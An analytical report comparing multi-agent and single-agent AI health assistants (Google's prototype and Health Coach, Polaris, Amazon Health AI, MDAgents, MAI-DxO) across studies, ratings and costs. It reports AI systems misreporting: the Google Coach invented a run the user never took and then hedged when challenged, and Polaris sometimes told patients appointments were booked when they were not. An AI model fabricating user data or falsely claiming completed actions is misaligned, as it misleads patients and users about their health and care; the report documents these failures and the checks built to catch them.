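Each turn has four steps: infer what the user needs, choose the agents, review the draft reply and update the memory. A single prompt covers the first two. If the request is outside the system's scope, such as finding a local doctor or fixing a device, an ordinary Gemini model answers it. Otherwise, the orchestrator matches the request to one of six workflows. In each workflow, one agent leads and the others supply information.

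| Kind of question | Main agent | Supporting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about a health topic, or a summary of a health record | Knowledge | None |
| A calculation on data from one source | Data | None |
| Data that need outside knowledge to interpret, such as why a measure changed | Knowledge | Data |
| General wellness advice, goals or plans | Coach | None |
| Advice, goals or plans based on the user's data | Coach | Data |
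| Areas to improve, or advice on a health condition | Coach | Data, knowledge |

Two more rules in the prompt favour larger teams. If a question fits several workflows, the orchestrator must choose the one with the most supporting agents, and it must add the data agent whenever the user's data might be even slightly relevant. These rules put low burden ahead of simplicity, and they probably explain why the full system makes almost as many model calls as one that always uses all three agents.

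As in the sleep example, the orchestrator then writes a question for each agent, the main agent drafts a reply, and the model reviews the draft. Heydari and colleagues say this review checks coherence, completeness and accuracy, but their published prompt is designed only to avoid asking users for things their data can show. It does not instruct the model to check figures or medical claims. The model also cannot send a question to an agent that the orchestrator left out at the start.

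The review may sometimes miss even the questions it is meant to catch. In the preprint's overview diagram, the assistant asks a user what time they usually go to bed and wake up, and the review prompt gives almost the same question as an example of what to avoid. However, the diagram may show a draft from before the review.

In the last step, the orchestrator saves the user's goals, obstacles and preferences to memory, along with the agents' findings. The memory could help a great deal over weeks of use, but each test covered one conversation per system. All three systems also received the full conversation so far in their prompts, so the memory had less to add.

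### One turn, step by step

The preprint's supplement contains a full conversation with one of the 50 personas, the 54-year-old woman with diabetes. She begins by asking how to get her BMI below 30, return to 10,000 steps a day and avoid going back to hospital. The supplement shows only the messages between her and the system, but the prompts indicate what probably happened in between:

1. The orchestrator recognises a request for a plan based on personal data, which calls for the coach and the data agent. Her wish to stay out of hospital could also count as a question about a health condition. If the orchestrator sees it that way, it must choose the larger workflow and add the knowledge agent.
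2. It writes a question for each agent. The data agent's would cover her current BMI, the weight she needs to reach and her average steps.
3. The data agent reports a BMI of 36.1, a target weight of about 83 kg and an average of 5,463 steps a day. The target implies a height of about 1.66 m, since 30 × 1.66² is roughly 83, and a current weight of about 100 kg.
4. The coach drafts a reply. It does not yet know why she wants to change, so its rules on timing keep it from giving advice.
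5. The review finds nothing to follow up, because no watch can record a person's motives.
6. The user sees the three figures and a question about why these goals matter to her. The orchestrator saves her goals to memory.

Later in the conversation, the woman mentions that her husband hears her snore and sometimes stop breathing. The system explains that this could be obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep, and tells her to see her doctor. She finishes with a plan to call the doctor, take several ten-minute walks a day and cook simple meals in a slow cooker.

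The team made little use of her data, though. The conversation includes only three numbers from her records, all in the first reply. When she said she woke up tired, the system discussed sleep apnoea in general terms without mentioning her watch's sleep data. The final plan has no step target and no date, even though the researchers had rewritten the coach's instructions to put more weight on progress. A single agent that can run Python could easily have worked out the same three numbers.

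### The two baselines

The single-agent baseline re-implements the Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA), which Merrill and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents*. PHIA answers questions about watch data by writing code and searching the web. People who rated its answers found them clear, relevant and unlikely to cause harm. Merrill and colleagues did not have health experts assess its recommendations, and they did not claim that it helps people change their behaviour. They built it to analyse data, so it was unlikely to do best in a comparison that is largely about coaching.

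Heydari and colleagues ran all three systems on Gemini 2.0 Pro. The single agent's prompt contains the data tables, worked examples, a short profile with the user's age, sex, height, weight and average steps, and an instruction to answer "in detail and with suggestions when appropriate". It contains no coaching method and no rule about asking questions before giving advice.

The prompt does not mention blood tests either, although the researchers state that all three systems had access to the same data about each persona. The rating forms also described blood tests as available to every system. If the published prompt is complete, the judges may have marked the single agent down for ignoring results it had not been given.

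The other baseline runs the full system's three specialists in parallel, using Kim and colleagues' independent architecture. Each specialist answers the user's question alone, and a final prompt merges the three answers.

Comparing the full system with the parallel baseline shows the effect of coordination, because both have the same specialists and the same model. The single-agent baseline differs from the full system in its number of agents, instructions, number of model calls and possibly its data, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using several agents.

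### Readers judge 150 transcripts

For the transcript study, a Gemini Flash model played each of the 50 personas, using the persona's data, life story and goals. It talked to each of the three systems until it judged that the persona's needs were met. This produced 150 transcripts. Twenty lay readers with experience of wearable devices read each persona's story and then the three transcripts in random order, without knowing which system had produced each one. They scored each conversation and ranked the three. Five professionals in fitness, nutrition and sport did the same with a more technical form. The lay readers spent 500 hours on this and the professionals spent 270.

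| Share of rankings | Full system | Parallel system | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers: first place | 48.7% | 24.8% | 26.5% |
| Lay readers: last place | 20.8% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Professionals: first place | 80.0% | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| Professionals: last place | 8.0% | 25.2% | 66.8% |

In Google's announcement, Heydari and colleagues wrote that both groups ranked the full system best in the majority of cases, but lay readers ranked it best in just under half.

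Lay readers gave the three systems similar scores except on the use of personal data. For overall quality, they gave the full system 85.1%, the parallel system 82.7% and the single agent 82.3%. The gaps were also under three points for health knowledge, coaching and the flow of the conversation. For the use of personal data, the full system scored 70.3%, the single agent 59.7% and the parallel system 54.9%.

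The score for using data reflects how much relevant data came up in a conversation, not whether the numbers were right. The instructions for both groups said that numerical accuracy was not the focus and that readers should ignore small differences between the systems' figures. The study therefore cannot show whether a specialist data agent calculates more accurately than a single agent, although greater accuracy is one of the main reasons for using a specialist.

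Using a model to play the user probably helped the systems that ask a lot of questions. People in Srinivas and colleagues' study often gave up on coaches that kept asking questions, but a simulated user doesn't get bored or run short of time. In the sample conversation, the woman accepts nearly every suggestion, then lists her own action items and thanks the system.

### Why professionals put the single agent last

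The lay readers liked the two baselines about equally, but the professionals ranked the single agent last in two-thirds of cases. Heydari and colleagues suggest that lay readers value a coherent narrative, while experts can assess the parts of a reply separately and appreciate the depth each specialist agent adds to the parallel system, even when the merged answer is clumsy.

The professionals' scores point to a narrower explanation.

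| What the professionals rated | Single agent | Parallel system | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of health information | 81.8% | 81.1% | 87.4% |
| Use of relevant personal data | 44.9% | 46.9% | 69.4% |
| Interpretation of the data | 62.7% | 63.9% | 77.2% |
| Clarity and brevity | 70.2% | 65.0% | 81.1% |
| Understanding and engagement | 55.4% | 66.4% | 86.1% |
| Helping users take charge | 48.9% | 59.2% | 81.2% |
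| Asking clarifying questions | 38.6% | 49.4% | 77.6% |
| Overall quality | 65.2% | 70.8% | 84.8% |

The parallel system had a data agent and a knowledge agent, but it did not score significantly higher than the single agent on the first three rows, and it was less clear. It led the single agent by 10 or 11 points on engagement, helping users take charge and asking clarifying questions. The coach's prompt covers all three, while the single agent's prompt covers none. So almost all the specialist depth that the professionals rewarded seems to have come from the coach.

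This would also explain why the lay readers saw little difference. Their form had no separate question about whether the system asked enough before giving advice. In the earlier test of the coach alone, users also noticed a smaller advantage than professional coaches did.

In the professionals' scores, the full system's largest lead over the single agent was 39 points, for asking clarifying questions. Adding a few sentences to the single agent's prompt might have closed much of that gap. It might also have failed, since Gemini 1.5 Pro timed its advice badly when one prompt held all the coaching rules. The researchers did not test this change to the single agent.

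### People talk to the systems themselves

The live study in *Nature* replaced the model playing the user with 45 people aged 21 to 67. Heydari and colleagues matched each person to a persona with a similar health profile. Each participant learned the persona's story and data, then talked to all three systems as that persona, in an order that varied between participants. A conversation ended when the persona's needs were met, when it came to a natural close or after 15 minutes. Three professional coaches read all 135 conversations.

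| Ranked first for overall quality or preference | Full system | Parallel system | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 46.7% | 28.9% | 24.4% |
| Professional coaches | 66.7% | 20.7% | 12.6% |

The users' percentages correspond to 21, 13 and 11 people. By a chi-square test, a split at least that uneven would arise about 15% of the time if people had no real preference. The coaches' preference is much clearer: they gave the full system 72.8% for overall quality, against 64.3% for the parallel system and 54.4% for the single agent.

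The users' detailed scores fit the idea that coaching made the difference. The full system scored significantly higher than the single agent on personalised coaching, natural conversation, helping users take charge and overall quality. With a standard correction for testing nine measures, only the gains in coaching and natural conversation would remain significant. The researchers report no significant gain over the single agent in data analysis, which had been the full system's biggest lead among lay readers in the transcript study. Data analysis was, however, the only one of these measures on which the full system scored significantly higher than the parallel system.

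The live study is more realistic than the transcript study because people could interrupt, disagree or lose patience. But they were playing someone else. A person playing a woman who has just left hospital can judge whether a reply sounds helpful, but not whether she would still be taking the walks a month later.

The researchers also added random delays to the systems' responses and told participants to ignore speed in their ratings. This makes sense for a study of reply quality, but it means the ratings leave out the single agent's clearest advantage, which is speed.

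### What each reply costs

Heydari and colleagues measured the cost on the conversations from the transcript study.

| System | Model calls per reply | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3.0 | 36 seconds |
| Full system | 6.5 | 205 seconds |
| Parallel system | 7.0 | 244 seconds |

The preprint's limitations section gives 244 seconds for the full system, but its results section gives that time for the parallel system. The *Nature* version gives 205 seconds for the full system in both sections.

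At the full system's average speed, the woman would have waited about 38 minutes for the 11 replies in the sample conversation, compared with less than 7 minutes with the single agent. The full system could have given about four replies at that speed within the live study's 15-minute limit, so either the live version was faster, the conversations were short, or the limit did not count waiting. The researchers give no response times for the live study.

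The full system made about twice as many calls as the single agent but took more than five times as long, averaging about 32 seconds per call compared with 12. It may have processed or written more text per call, in which case the difference in compute is larger than the difference in calls. But the extra time could also have come from running code and searching the web, and the researchers do not report token counts.

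The parallel system was the slowest of the three, although agents working simultaneously should take only as long as the slowest agent, plus the time to merge their answers. Its three agents may well have run one after another. Heydari and colleagues list parallel execution among the ways to make the full system faster, so some of the delay seems avoidable.

### Whether designers should leave single models behind

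In the preprint, Heydari and colleagues conclude that their findings "champion a move away from monolithic models toward modular, multi-agent systems". In the more cautious *Nature* version, they present the results as support for a modular design and say they do not claim their configuration is universally optimal.

The best evidence for the paper's conclusion is the comparison with the parallel system. That system used the same specialists and model and made slightly more calls, yet both groups of professionals rated it well below the full system, so extra compute cannot explain the result. Coordination helps a team, most plausibly because the coach receives the data agent's findings before it replies. A single agent has this benefit without coordination, since its analysis and advice share one context.

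The comparison with the single agent is a weaker test because the full system made more than twice as many calls, so it does not meet Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's condition on budgets. The parallel system also made more than twice as many calls as the single agent, and lay readers liked it no better, so more calls do not guarantee better answers. But the researchers did not test the single agent with extra calls. It could have used one for the same review, since checking a draft against the user's data does not require a second agent.

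Neither version of the paper reports an ablation of the review or the memory. The full system differs from the parallel one in how it chooses agents, rewrites questions, orders the work, reviews drafts and stores findings. Any of these could account for most of the gain, so a builder who wanted to cut the 205 seconds would not know which to remove.

*Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (November 2026) isolated a single change by comparing two versions of a language-model coach. Both had the same model, watch history and structure for a 12-week plan, but only one also received an estimate of the person's "health age" and simulated forecasts of how it would change under different habits. Any systematic difference between the two can be attributed to this extra information. The study did not test whether to divide an assistant into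 agents, but the same approach would work for Google's system if the single agent also had the team's instructions, the blood results and a review call.

The findings for the full system may also not hold for newer models, because they come from the Gemini 2 generation. The researchers ran the data and knowledge agents on GPT and Claude models as well and found that their advantages over the plain models held, but they describe no such test for the coach or the full system. Separate agents may be less necessary with a newer model, but the specialists would improve too, so the comparison could shift in either direction.

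No other team seems to have repeated the comparison, although Heydari and colleagues have released their code and the 50 personas. Later work has built on the design. *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026) discusses both PHIA and Google's full system, but does not present specialised roles as a contribution in themselves. It focuses on recording what the user wants, which tasks follow from that, and which earlier results each agent receives, with the aim of reducing the loss of information between agents. Google's three-way comparison did not measure that loss directly, because the judges saw only the finished conversations.

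None of these studies measured health outcomes. Heydari and colleagues state that their evidence covers conversation quality and short-term performance, and that lasting changes in behaviour would need studies of real users over many sessions. The full system might do better in such a study if its better coaching keeps people motivated, but the single agent, which replies in 36 seconds, might do better if people stop using an assistant that takes more than three minutes.

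## Health assistants in public use: Google Health Coach, Polaris and Amazon Health AI

Three companies now run multi-agent health assistants for the public. Google Health Coach advises people who wear Google's watches and fitness bands. The US company Hippocratic AI uses Polaris to talk to patients by phone on behalf of hospitals and health insurers. Amazon Health AI answers medical questions and connects people to doctors. None of the companies offers its assistant for diagnosis, which distinguishes these products from the panels of doctor agents that researchers have tested against single models.

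These assistants have far more users than the studies of Google's prototype had participants, but they provide less evidence on whether to divide the work among several agents. Of the three companies, only Hippocratic AI, which makes Polaris, reports figures for its main model working alone, and those figures mostly show the effect of adding safety checks.

### Google Health Coach: from experiment to subscription

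The Coach grew out of Insights Explorer, an experimental Fitbit chatbot whose users answered the survey that informed the research prototype. Between October 2024 and February 2025, 13,300 people used the chatbot, according to *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025). Its modules ran in a fixed sequence. One identified the measures and dates in a question, others fetched the data and ran any calculations, and the last wrote the explanation.

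Users liked seeing trends and links between measures such as activity and sleep, but complained that the assistant covered too few kinds of data, told them obvious things and forgot earlier conversations. Google then built an expanded version, Ask Coach, which could write code and keep a memory. The memory stores short summaries, so "I love bananas" becomes "Likes bananas". Newer entries replace older ones that contradict them, and a filter drops outdated entries.

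In October 2025, Google opened a public preview of a new health coach to Fitbit Premium subscribers in the United States. Thng (2026), in *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach*, announced that preview users could soon link their medical records and continuous glucose monitors. More than 500,000 people tried the preview and sent over a million pieces of feedback, according to Android Authority's *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice* (2026). Google began the general release on May 19, 2026, under the name Google Health Coach, as part of a $9.99-a-month subscription. The Coach can draw on sleep, workouts, food, menstrual cycles, local weather and medical records, if the user shares them.

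#### A conversation agent in place of a coach

Patel and Thng (2025), in *How we are building the personal health coach*, describe three kinds of agent:

- **The conversation agent** works out what the user wants, gathers context, assigns work to the other agents and writes the reply. It is also the orchestrator.
- **The data science agent** fetches, analyses and summarises data such as sleep and workout records, and writes code when it needs to.
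- **Domain experts** know a particular field. Their example is a fitness expert, which writes a training plan and changes it as the user progresses.

Patel and Thng illustrate the Coach with the question "Do I get better sleep after exercising?" The Coach checks whether there are enough recent data, chooses a measure of sleep and compares the relevant days. It compares the result with the user's usual values and those of the wider population, takes earlier conversations into account and then gives advice. Most of these steps would fall to the data science agent, though Patel and Thng do not say which agent handles each one.

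In the research prototype, coaching was a separate sub-agent, and the orchestrator did not talk to the user. In the product, the agent that talks to the user also directs the others, which removes one handoff where information can be lost. If a user mentions that she works night shifts, the agent that receives the message also writes the advice. The data science agent still depends on the conversation agent to pass this on, and without it could treat her daytime sleep as missing data.

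The change may also have a drawback. The conversation agent presumably needs instructions for both coaching and assigning work, which could bring back the badly timed advice seen in the prototype's pilots. Patel and Thng do not explain why the product is structured differently.

Google's *Learn more about the research behind the new personal health coach* lists the prototype paper first among five pieces of research. But the paper's results support the Coach only indirectly, because the product's published structure lacks the coaching sub-agent that professional judges seem to have valued most.

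#### SHARP: rating answers on five principles

Google evaluates the Coach with the SHARP framework (safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation). Winslow and colleagues developed it using Insights Explorer and Ask Coach. Fifteen clinical raters (physicians and scientists) and 18 generalists rated the systems' answers. The generalists did not rate safety, because judging harm takes specialist knowledge.

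| Principle | What raters judge | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | How much harm could follow if the user acted on the answer, and how likely that is | Clinical raters |
| Helpfulness | How useful the answer is, and how good it is overall | Generalists |
| Accuracy | Whether the system misread the question or got facts wrong, and whether medical statements fit the scientific consensus | Both groups |
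| Relevance | Whether the answer covers every part of the question and draws on the user's data | Generalists |
| Personalisation | Whether the system uses stored personal data correctly and in a suitable tone | Generalists |

The researchers wrote 385 realistic questions for Insights Explorer and 415 for Ask Coach. They also used 19,490 questions designed to provoke unsafe answers, either openly or through requests that only looked harmless. Automated raters extended the human ratings to more answers. By October 2025, SHARP had involved more than 1 million human annotations and over 100,000 hours of human evaluation, according to Patel and Thng.

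Winslow and colleagues tested the raters more thoroughly than most such projects do, measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Detailed written guidelines raised the median alpha from 0.05 to 0.75. In a second experiment, raters with guidelines but no training reached only 0.22, while raters who also practised on examples and got immediate feedback reached 0.80. Because guidelines alone gave such different results in the two experiments, agreement must also depend heavily on the particular raters and questions.

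The SHARP paper reports no scores for the quality of either system's answers. Its design also could not show whether dividing the work among agents helps, because raters judged each answer on its own rather than against another system's answer. Google's published accounts of the Coach do not compare it with a single agent.

#### Errors after launch

Will Sattelberg of 9to5Google tried the Coach just before its general release. According to Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026), the Coach correctly referred to his previous night's sleep and a workout from the day before, but also to a 5-mile run he had never taken. When he challenged it, the Coach replied that it had made up the run, but also that he might have failed to record one. The OECD's public database of AI incidents now lists the case as *Google AI Health Coach Fabricates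 Fitness Data, Undermining Trust* (2026).

More complaints followed the release. Blake (2026), in *'The coach suggested I ditch my dog'*, reported that users were getting highly questionable fitness advice. In TechRadar's *'This is a neverending fight'*, users describe a food log that greatly overestimated the calories in eggs and underestimated those in Greek yogurt, and one said that the app also changed their workouts at random. A later update lets users hide the Coach completely. By August, Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months*, found the app much improved but objected that its AI remembers too much and gives users too little control over their data. Insights Explorer's users had complained that it remembered nothing.

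These reports cannot be used to estimate an error rate, since people whose food logs work have little reason to post about them. They also do not show which agent made a mistake. The data science agent might have returned a run that was not in the records, or the conversation agent might have added one while writing the reply. The food errors may be unrelated to the agents. One user blamed incorrect entries in the food database, which would cause errors in any design.

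The invented run is the most informative case because a simple check could have caught it. Before sending a reply, a program could compare every workout in it with the user's list of workouts. Google's published description of the Coach includes no such check.

### Polaris: one model talks while others check

Hippocratic AI built Polaris around checks of this kind. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for phone calls that nurses and other staff would otherwise make, such as checking on a patient with heart failure after a hospital stay or preparing someone for a colonoscopy. A main model holds the conversation, and support agents specialise in medication, laboratory results and vital signs, nutrition, hospital policy and privacy, among other areas. The company calls this arrangement a constellation.

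The company divides the work mainly because the goals conflict. The main model has to be warm and fluent, while checking a dose calls for precision. The company also wants redundancy, since a specialist may catch something the main model misses. It can also update the medication agent when a new drug appears without retraining everything else.

Each turn works roughly as follows:

1. Speech recognition software turns the patient's words into text.
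2. The surrounding program writes a prompt for each support agent from the conversation so far.
3. Each support agent returns its findings in a fixed format of named fields and values.
4. The program updates its record of the call and turns the findings into short tasks for the main model.
5. The main model reads the conversation, the record and the tasks, and writes the reply that the patient hears.

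Mukherjee and colleagues write the fourth step as

S(t+1) = Update(S(t), O(2), …, O(n))

where S is the record of the call and O(2) to O(n) are the outputs of the support agents. Ordinary code carries out the update, so Polaris has no orchestrator in the sense of a language model that assigns the work. The arrangement is otherwise close to Kim and colleagues' centralised architecture.

Polaris's support agents get prompts built from the conversation itself, so they can pick up a detail that the main model ignored. An orchestrator that rewrites questions for its sub-agents can lose such a detail at handoff.

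If a patient says that she takes dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, and asks whether an HbA1c of 5 is normal, the laboratory agent finds that 5 is in the normal range and below her previous value of 6.5. The medication agent adds that dulaglutide lowers HbA1c, and the main model combines the two findings in one reply. If a patient gives a systolic blood pressure of 500, the laboratory agent recognises that the figure is impossible, and the main model asks whether it was a mistake.

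On the phone, a long pause is awkward, so the support agents run in parallel. The main model waits only for those whose findings it needs straight away. Others may report a turn later, so a correction can arrive after the patient has heard the mistake. Mukherjee and colleagues also note that the support agents raise false alarms that distract the main model and sometimes make conflicting requests, and that the main model needs extra training to handle their requests.

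#### What Hippocratic AI compared

For the 2024 paper, more than 1,100 US nurses and 130 physicians posed as patients and rated their conversations. Overall, Polaris performed about as well as human nurses on medical safety, patient education and bedside manner. The company also tested the support agents on their own tasks, and they did much better than OpenAI's GPT-4, a larger general model, and Meta's LLaMA-2 70B, which is similar in size to the agents.

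Neither comparison isolates the effect of dividing the work among agents. The first compared a whole system with people. In the second, the company had trained its agents on examples of the tasks in the test, so the result mainly shows the value of specialised training.

Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 2.0* describes a constellation three times the size of the first. Chief executive Munjal Shah, quoted on a page by NVIDIA, whose chips run such models, counts 22 models, one that talks and 21 that supervise it. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports over thirty supervisors in Polaris 4. The company has since launched Polaris 5.0, according to BriefGlance's *Hippocratic AI Claims Voice AI Breakthrough, Outpaces Frontier Models in Healthcare*.

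Unlike Google's accounts, the paper on Polaris 4 compares error rates for the full constellation, its main model alone and GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that many voice assistants have used. The table shows these rates, which, like the other Polaris figures here, are the company's own.

| Task | GPT-4o | Main model alone | Full constellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
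| Medications | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Deciding when to bring in a person | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Booking appointments | 23.1% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Filling in forms | 64.6% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Recognising medical terms in speech | 12.8% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Getting through automated phone menus | 49.7% | 18.0% | 18.0% |

To bring medication errors down from 3.1% to 0.01%, the other models have to prevent about 997 of every 1,000 mistakes the main model would make. The last two rows show no gain, so extra models help only where one of them can check the work. If the speech recogniser mishears a drug's name, every agent that reads the transcript starts from the same mistake.

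This is strong evidence that the main model needs help, but it does not show that several agents are better than the best single agent. Hippocratic AI trained the main model to work with support agents, so it was not trained to do the job alone. The constellation also uses far more computation. In the version Shah described, the talking model had 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and all 22 models together had 4.2 trillion, about ten times as many. The company combined results from several kinds of test in one table, so the columns may not come from the same conversations.

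Polaris has a better reason to divide the work than Google's prototype had, because it talks to patients by phone and needs to reply quickly. Its main model begins its reply after about 0.4 seconds. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the general models with the highest scores on a test of supportive conversation take between 2 and 22 seconds. A single agent could check its own answers, but the patient would have to wait while it did. Supervisors that run in parallel can check the call without adding their full running time to each pause.

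The effect of the appointment checker is easier to isolate because the test added only that component. In thousands of audited interactions, the system wrongly told patients that it had booked an appointment 0.49% of the time without the checker and 0.13% with it. The checker uses both rules and models, and queries the hospital's scheduling system to see whether the booking exists. Other checks after the call caught the remaining cases within minutes, in time for staff to phone the patient back.

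Hippocratic AI also reports how often clinicians judged the system's advice correct. The rate rose from 93.23% for the first version to 99.90% for the fourth, compared with 81.16% for human clinicians. The clinicians' rate is so low that the test may have covered something narrower than ordinary competence. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to safety. The first version was right more often than the clinicians, but 0.38% of its advice could have caused severe harm or death, while none of theirs could. The company found no potentially harmful errors in the fourth version.

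Between June and August 2025, the share of Polaris calls that needed an immediate transfer to a person or a human review within a day fell from 3.4% to 0.77%. This saves staff time but makes the remaining automatic checks more important.

### Amazon Health AI: agents that audit the conversation

Amazon introduced Health AI in January 2026 for members of One Medical, its chain of primary care clinics, and opened it to more of the public in March (HIT Consultant, 2026). The assistant explains laboratory results and medical records, answers questions about symptoms, arranges prescription renewals and books appointments.

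Amazon says Health AI is a multi-agent system and lists four kinds of agent. A core agent talks to the patient, sub-agents handle specific workflows, auditor agents review conversations as they happen, and sentinel agents monitor the whole system. The system can pass cases to human clinicians for review. Amazon does not explain what triggers an auditor, how sentinels differ from auditors in practice, or whether either can stop a reply before the patient reads it.

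If Health AI is uncertain about a clinical recommendation, it refers the patient to a clinician, who can reply by message or video or see them in person. In Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*, One Medical's chief medical officer, Andrew Diamond, says that automated evaluations cover every interaction and that a fraction also go to a group of clinicians who supervise safety.

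Before launch, Amazon's clinicians tested Health AI on artificial conversations about clinical safety, emergencies and compliance. The company required it to match or exceed clinicians on safety-critical decisions, but its announcement includes no test figures, no comparison with a version without auditors and no referral rate. The referral rate would be useful because an assistant can look safe by sending too many people to a doctor, and Amazon charges $29 for a consultation outside its free introductory offer and its memberships.

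### Separating skills and separating checks

The three assistants divide the work along different lines.

| Assistant | Separate agents for skills | Separate checks during a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Google Health Coach | Data analysis, and fields such as fitness | None described |
| Polaris | Medication, laboratory results, nutrition, hospital policy and others | The same specialists, plus checkers for bookings and documents |
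| Amazon Health AI | Specific workflows | Auditor and sentinel agents |

Google Health Coach divides work among agents by skill and, as far as its published description shows, relies on instructions and evaluation with SHARP for safety. Polaris often combines specialist skills and safety checks in the same agent. For example, a medication agent that supplies facts for a reply can also detect that the patient has the dose wrong. Amazon Health AI assigns safety checks to dedicated agents.

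A separate checker is useful if it catches mistakes that the speaking agent misses, even when a single agent can handle several skills well. It works best when it can compare the reply with an independent source, as the appointment checker does with the hospital's schedule. An auditor that only reads the conversation has less to go on, and may well make the same mistakes as the speaking agent if both run on the same base model. Amazon can use different models for different tasks, but it does not say whether its auditors and core agent use different ones.

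A builder can therefore add checks without splitting the skills among several agents. One agent would analyse the data, supply the medical knowledge and coach the user, and a checker would compare its replies with the records. For Google Health Coach, the checker could start with the list of workouts.

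## Panels of doctor agents against single models

Hospitals call in specialists for hard cases, and several research teams have tried to copy this with language models. Their systems attempt diagnosis, which the deployed health assistants leave to doctors. The agents take roles such as cardiologist, oncologist or sceptical colleague, discuss the case and settle on an answer.

The evidence that panels of doctor agents beat one well-prompted model is weak. MDAgents, an early design, did well in its own tests but poorly in a later one. Microsoft's MAI-DxO made diagnosis much cheaper but improved the best model's accuracy only slightly. MedAgentBoard compared several published agent teams with single models and found that the teams had the largest advantage where they could run code and the single model could not.

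### MDAgents: matching the team to the case

Earlier medical teams used the same arrangement of agents for every question. Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *MDAgents*, let the system choose one. A moderator agent, prompted to act as a general practitioner, first sorts the question by difficulty:

- Low: a common acute illness or a stable chronic condition. One agent answers, with three worked examples in its prompt.
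- Moderate: several factors interact. A recruiter agent picks specialists, who discuss the question for a limited number of rounds. If they disagree, the moderator reads the discussion and sends each of them feedback.
- High: for example, several chronic diseases at once, or complicated surgery. Whole teams work in sequence, from a first assessment to a final review, and each team builds on the reports of those before it.

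A final agent then gives the answer. On average, the low route took about 15 seconds, the moderate route 96 and the high route 226.

The researchers compared this design, MDAgents, with single-agent prompts and with teams of fixed shape on ten benchmarks, mostly using GPT-4. MDAgents came first on seven. It scored 88.7% on MedQA, which has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The best single-agent method, which sampled several lines of reasoning and took the majority answer, scored 83.9%. But each benchmark had only 50 test questions, so this lead amounts to two or three questions, though the researchers ran everything three times.

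MDAgents, which chooses a route for each question, scored 81.2% on text questions. When the researchers sent every question down the same route, the single agent scored 64.2%, the discussion group 71.6% and the sequence of teams 65.8%. The largest arrangement was hardly better than one agent, and most of the gain came from picking the right route for each question. To check that the moderator could do this, the researchers ran 25 MedQA questions ten times through each route. The moderator picked the route that worked best about 81% of the time, although this varied a lot between questions.

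Two additions also raised the average score. Searching a medical library alone raised it from 71.8% to 75.2%, and the moderator's review alone raised it to 77.6%. Together they raised it to 80.3%, a gain of 8.5 points (the paper's figure of 11.8% is relative to the starting score). A single agent could also search a library and review a draft.

### MAI-DxO: five roles and one model

Most of these benchmarks present the whole case at once, whereas a real doctor starts with a patient's complaint and has to decide what to ask and which tests are worth their price. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests those decisions on 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025.

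The diagnostician, human or machine, gets two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A gatekeeper model holds the full case file and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for. If the file doesn't mention a test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the diagnostician was on the wrong track. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. Each visit costs $300, and tests are priced mainly from a US health system's 2023 price list.

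Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and updates it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser selects up to three tests that best separate those diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could rule it out.
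- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests exist and the reasoning is consistent.

The five roles divide up the steps of reasoning through a case rather than the branches of medicine, and all of them need the same facts about the patient.

#### Accuracy and cost

The table shows results on all 304 cases. Every system in it runs on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

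| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with a short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with a final panel choosing | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel without a budget solved about ten more cases than plain o3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only several panels combined were significantly more accurate, and they had several attempts at each case while plain o3 had one. Nori and colleagues did not run o3 several times and combine its answers, so the last row does not show how much of the gain came from the roles and how much from the extra attempts.

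The panel raised accuracy by 11 points on average across models from several companies, and weaker models gained more. The gain was significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini. The researchers suggest that the explicit list of hypotheses and the systematic choice of tests help weaker models with reasoning they struggle to do alone.

The cost saving is much larger and holds for o3 too. The panel cut costs by 40% without a budget and by about 70% with one. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

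However, the short prompt for plain o3 does not mention money. It tells the model to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, and o3 did so at great expense. Dr. Stewardship's instructions are all about cost, and the budgeted version also receives price estimates. A single agent that knew the prices and was told to be frugal might save nearly as much, but the researchers did not test one. In their tests, a simple change of procedure also cut costs substantially. On the 56 newest cases, a panel that made one request at a time was as accurate as one that made requests in batches (both 83.9%), and its bill was $3,991 instead of $5,084.

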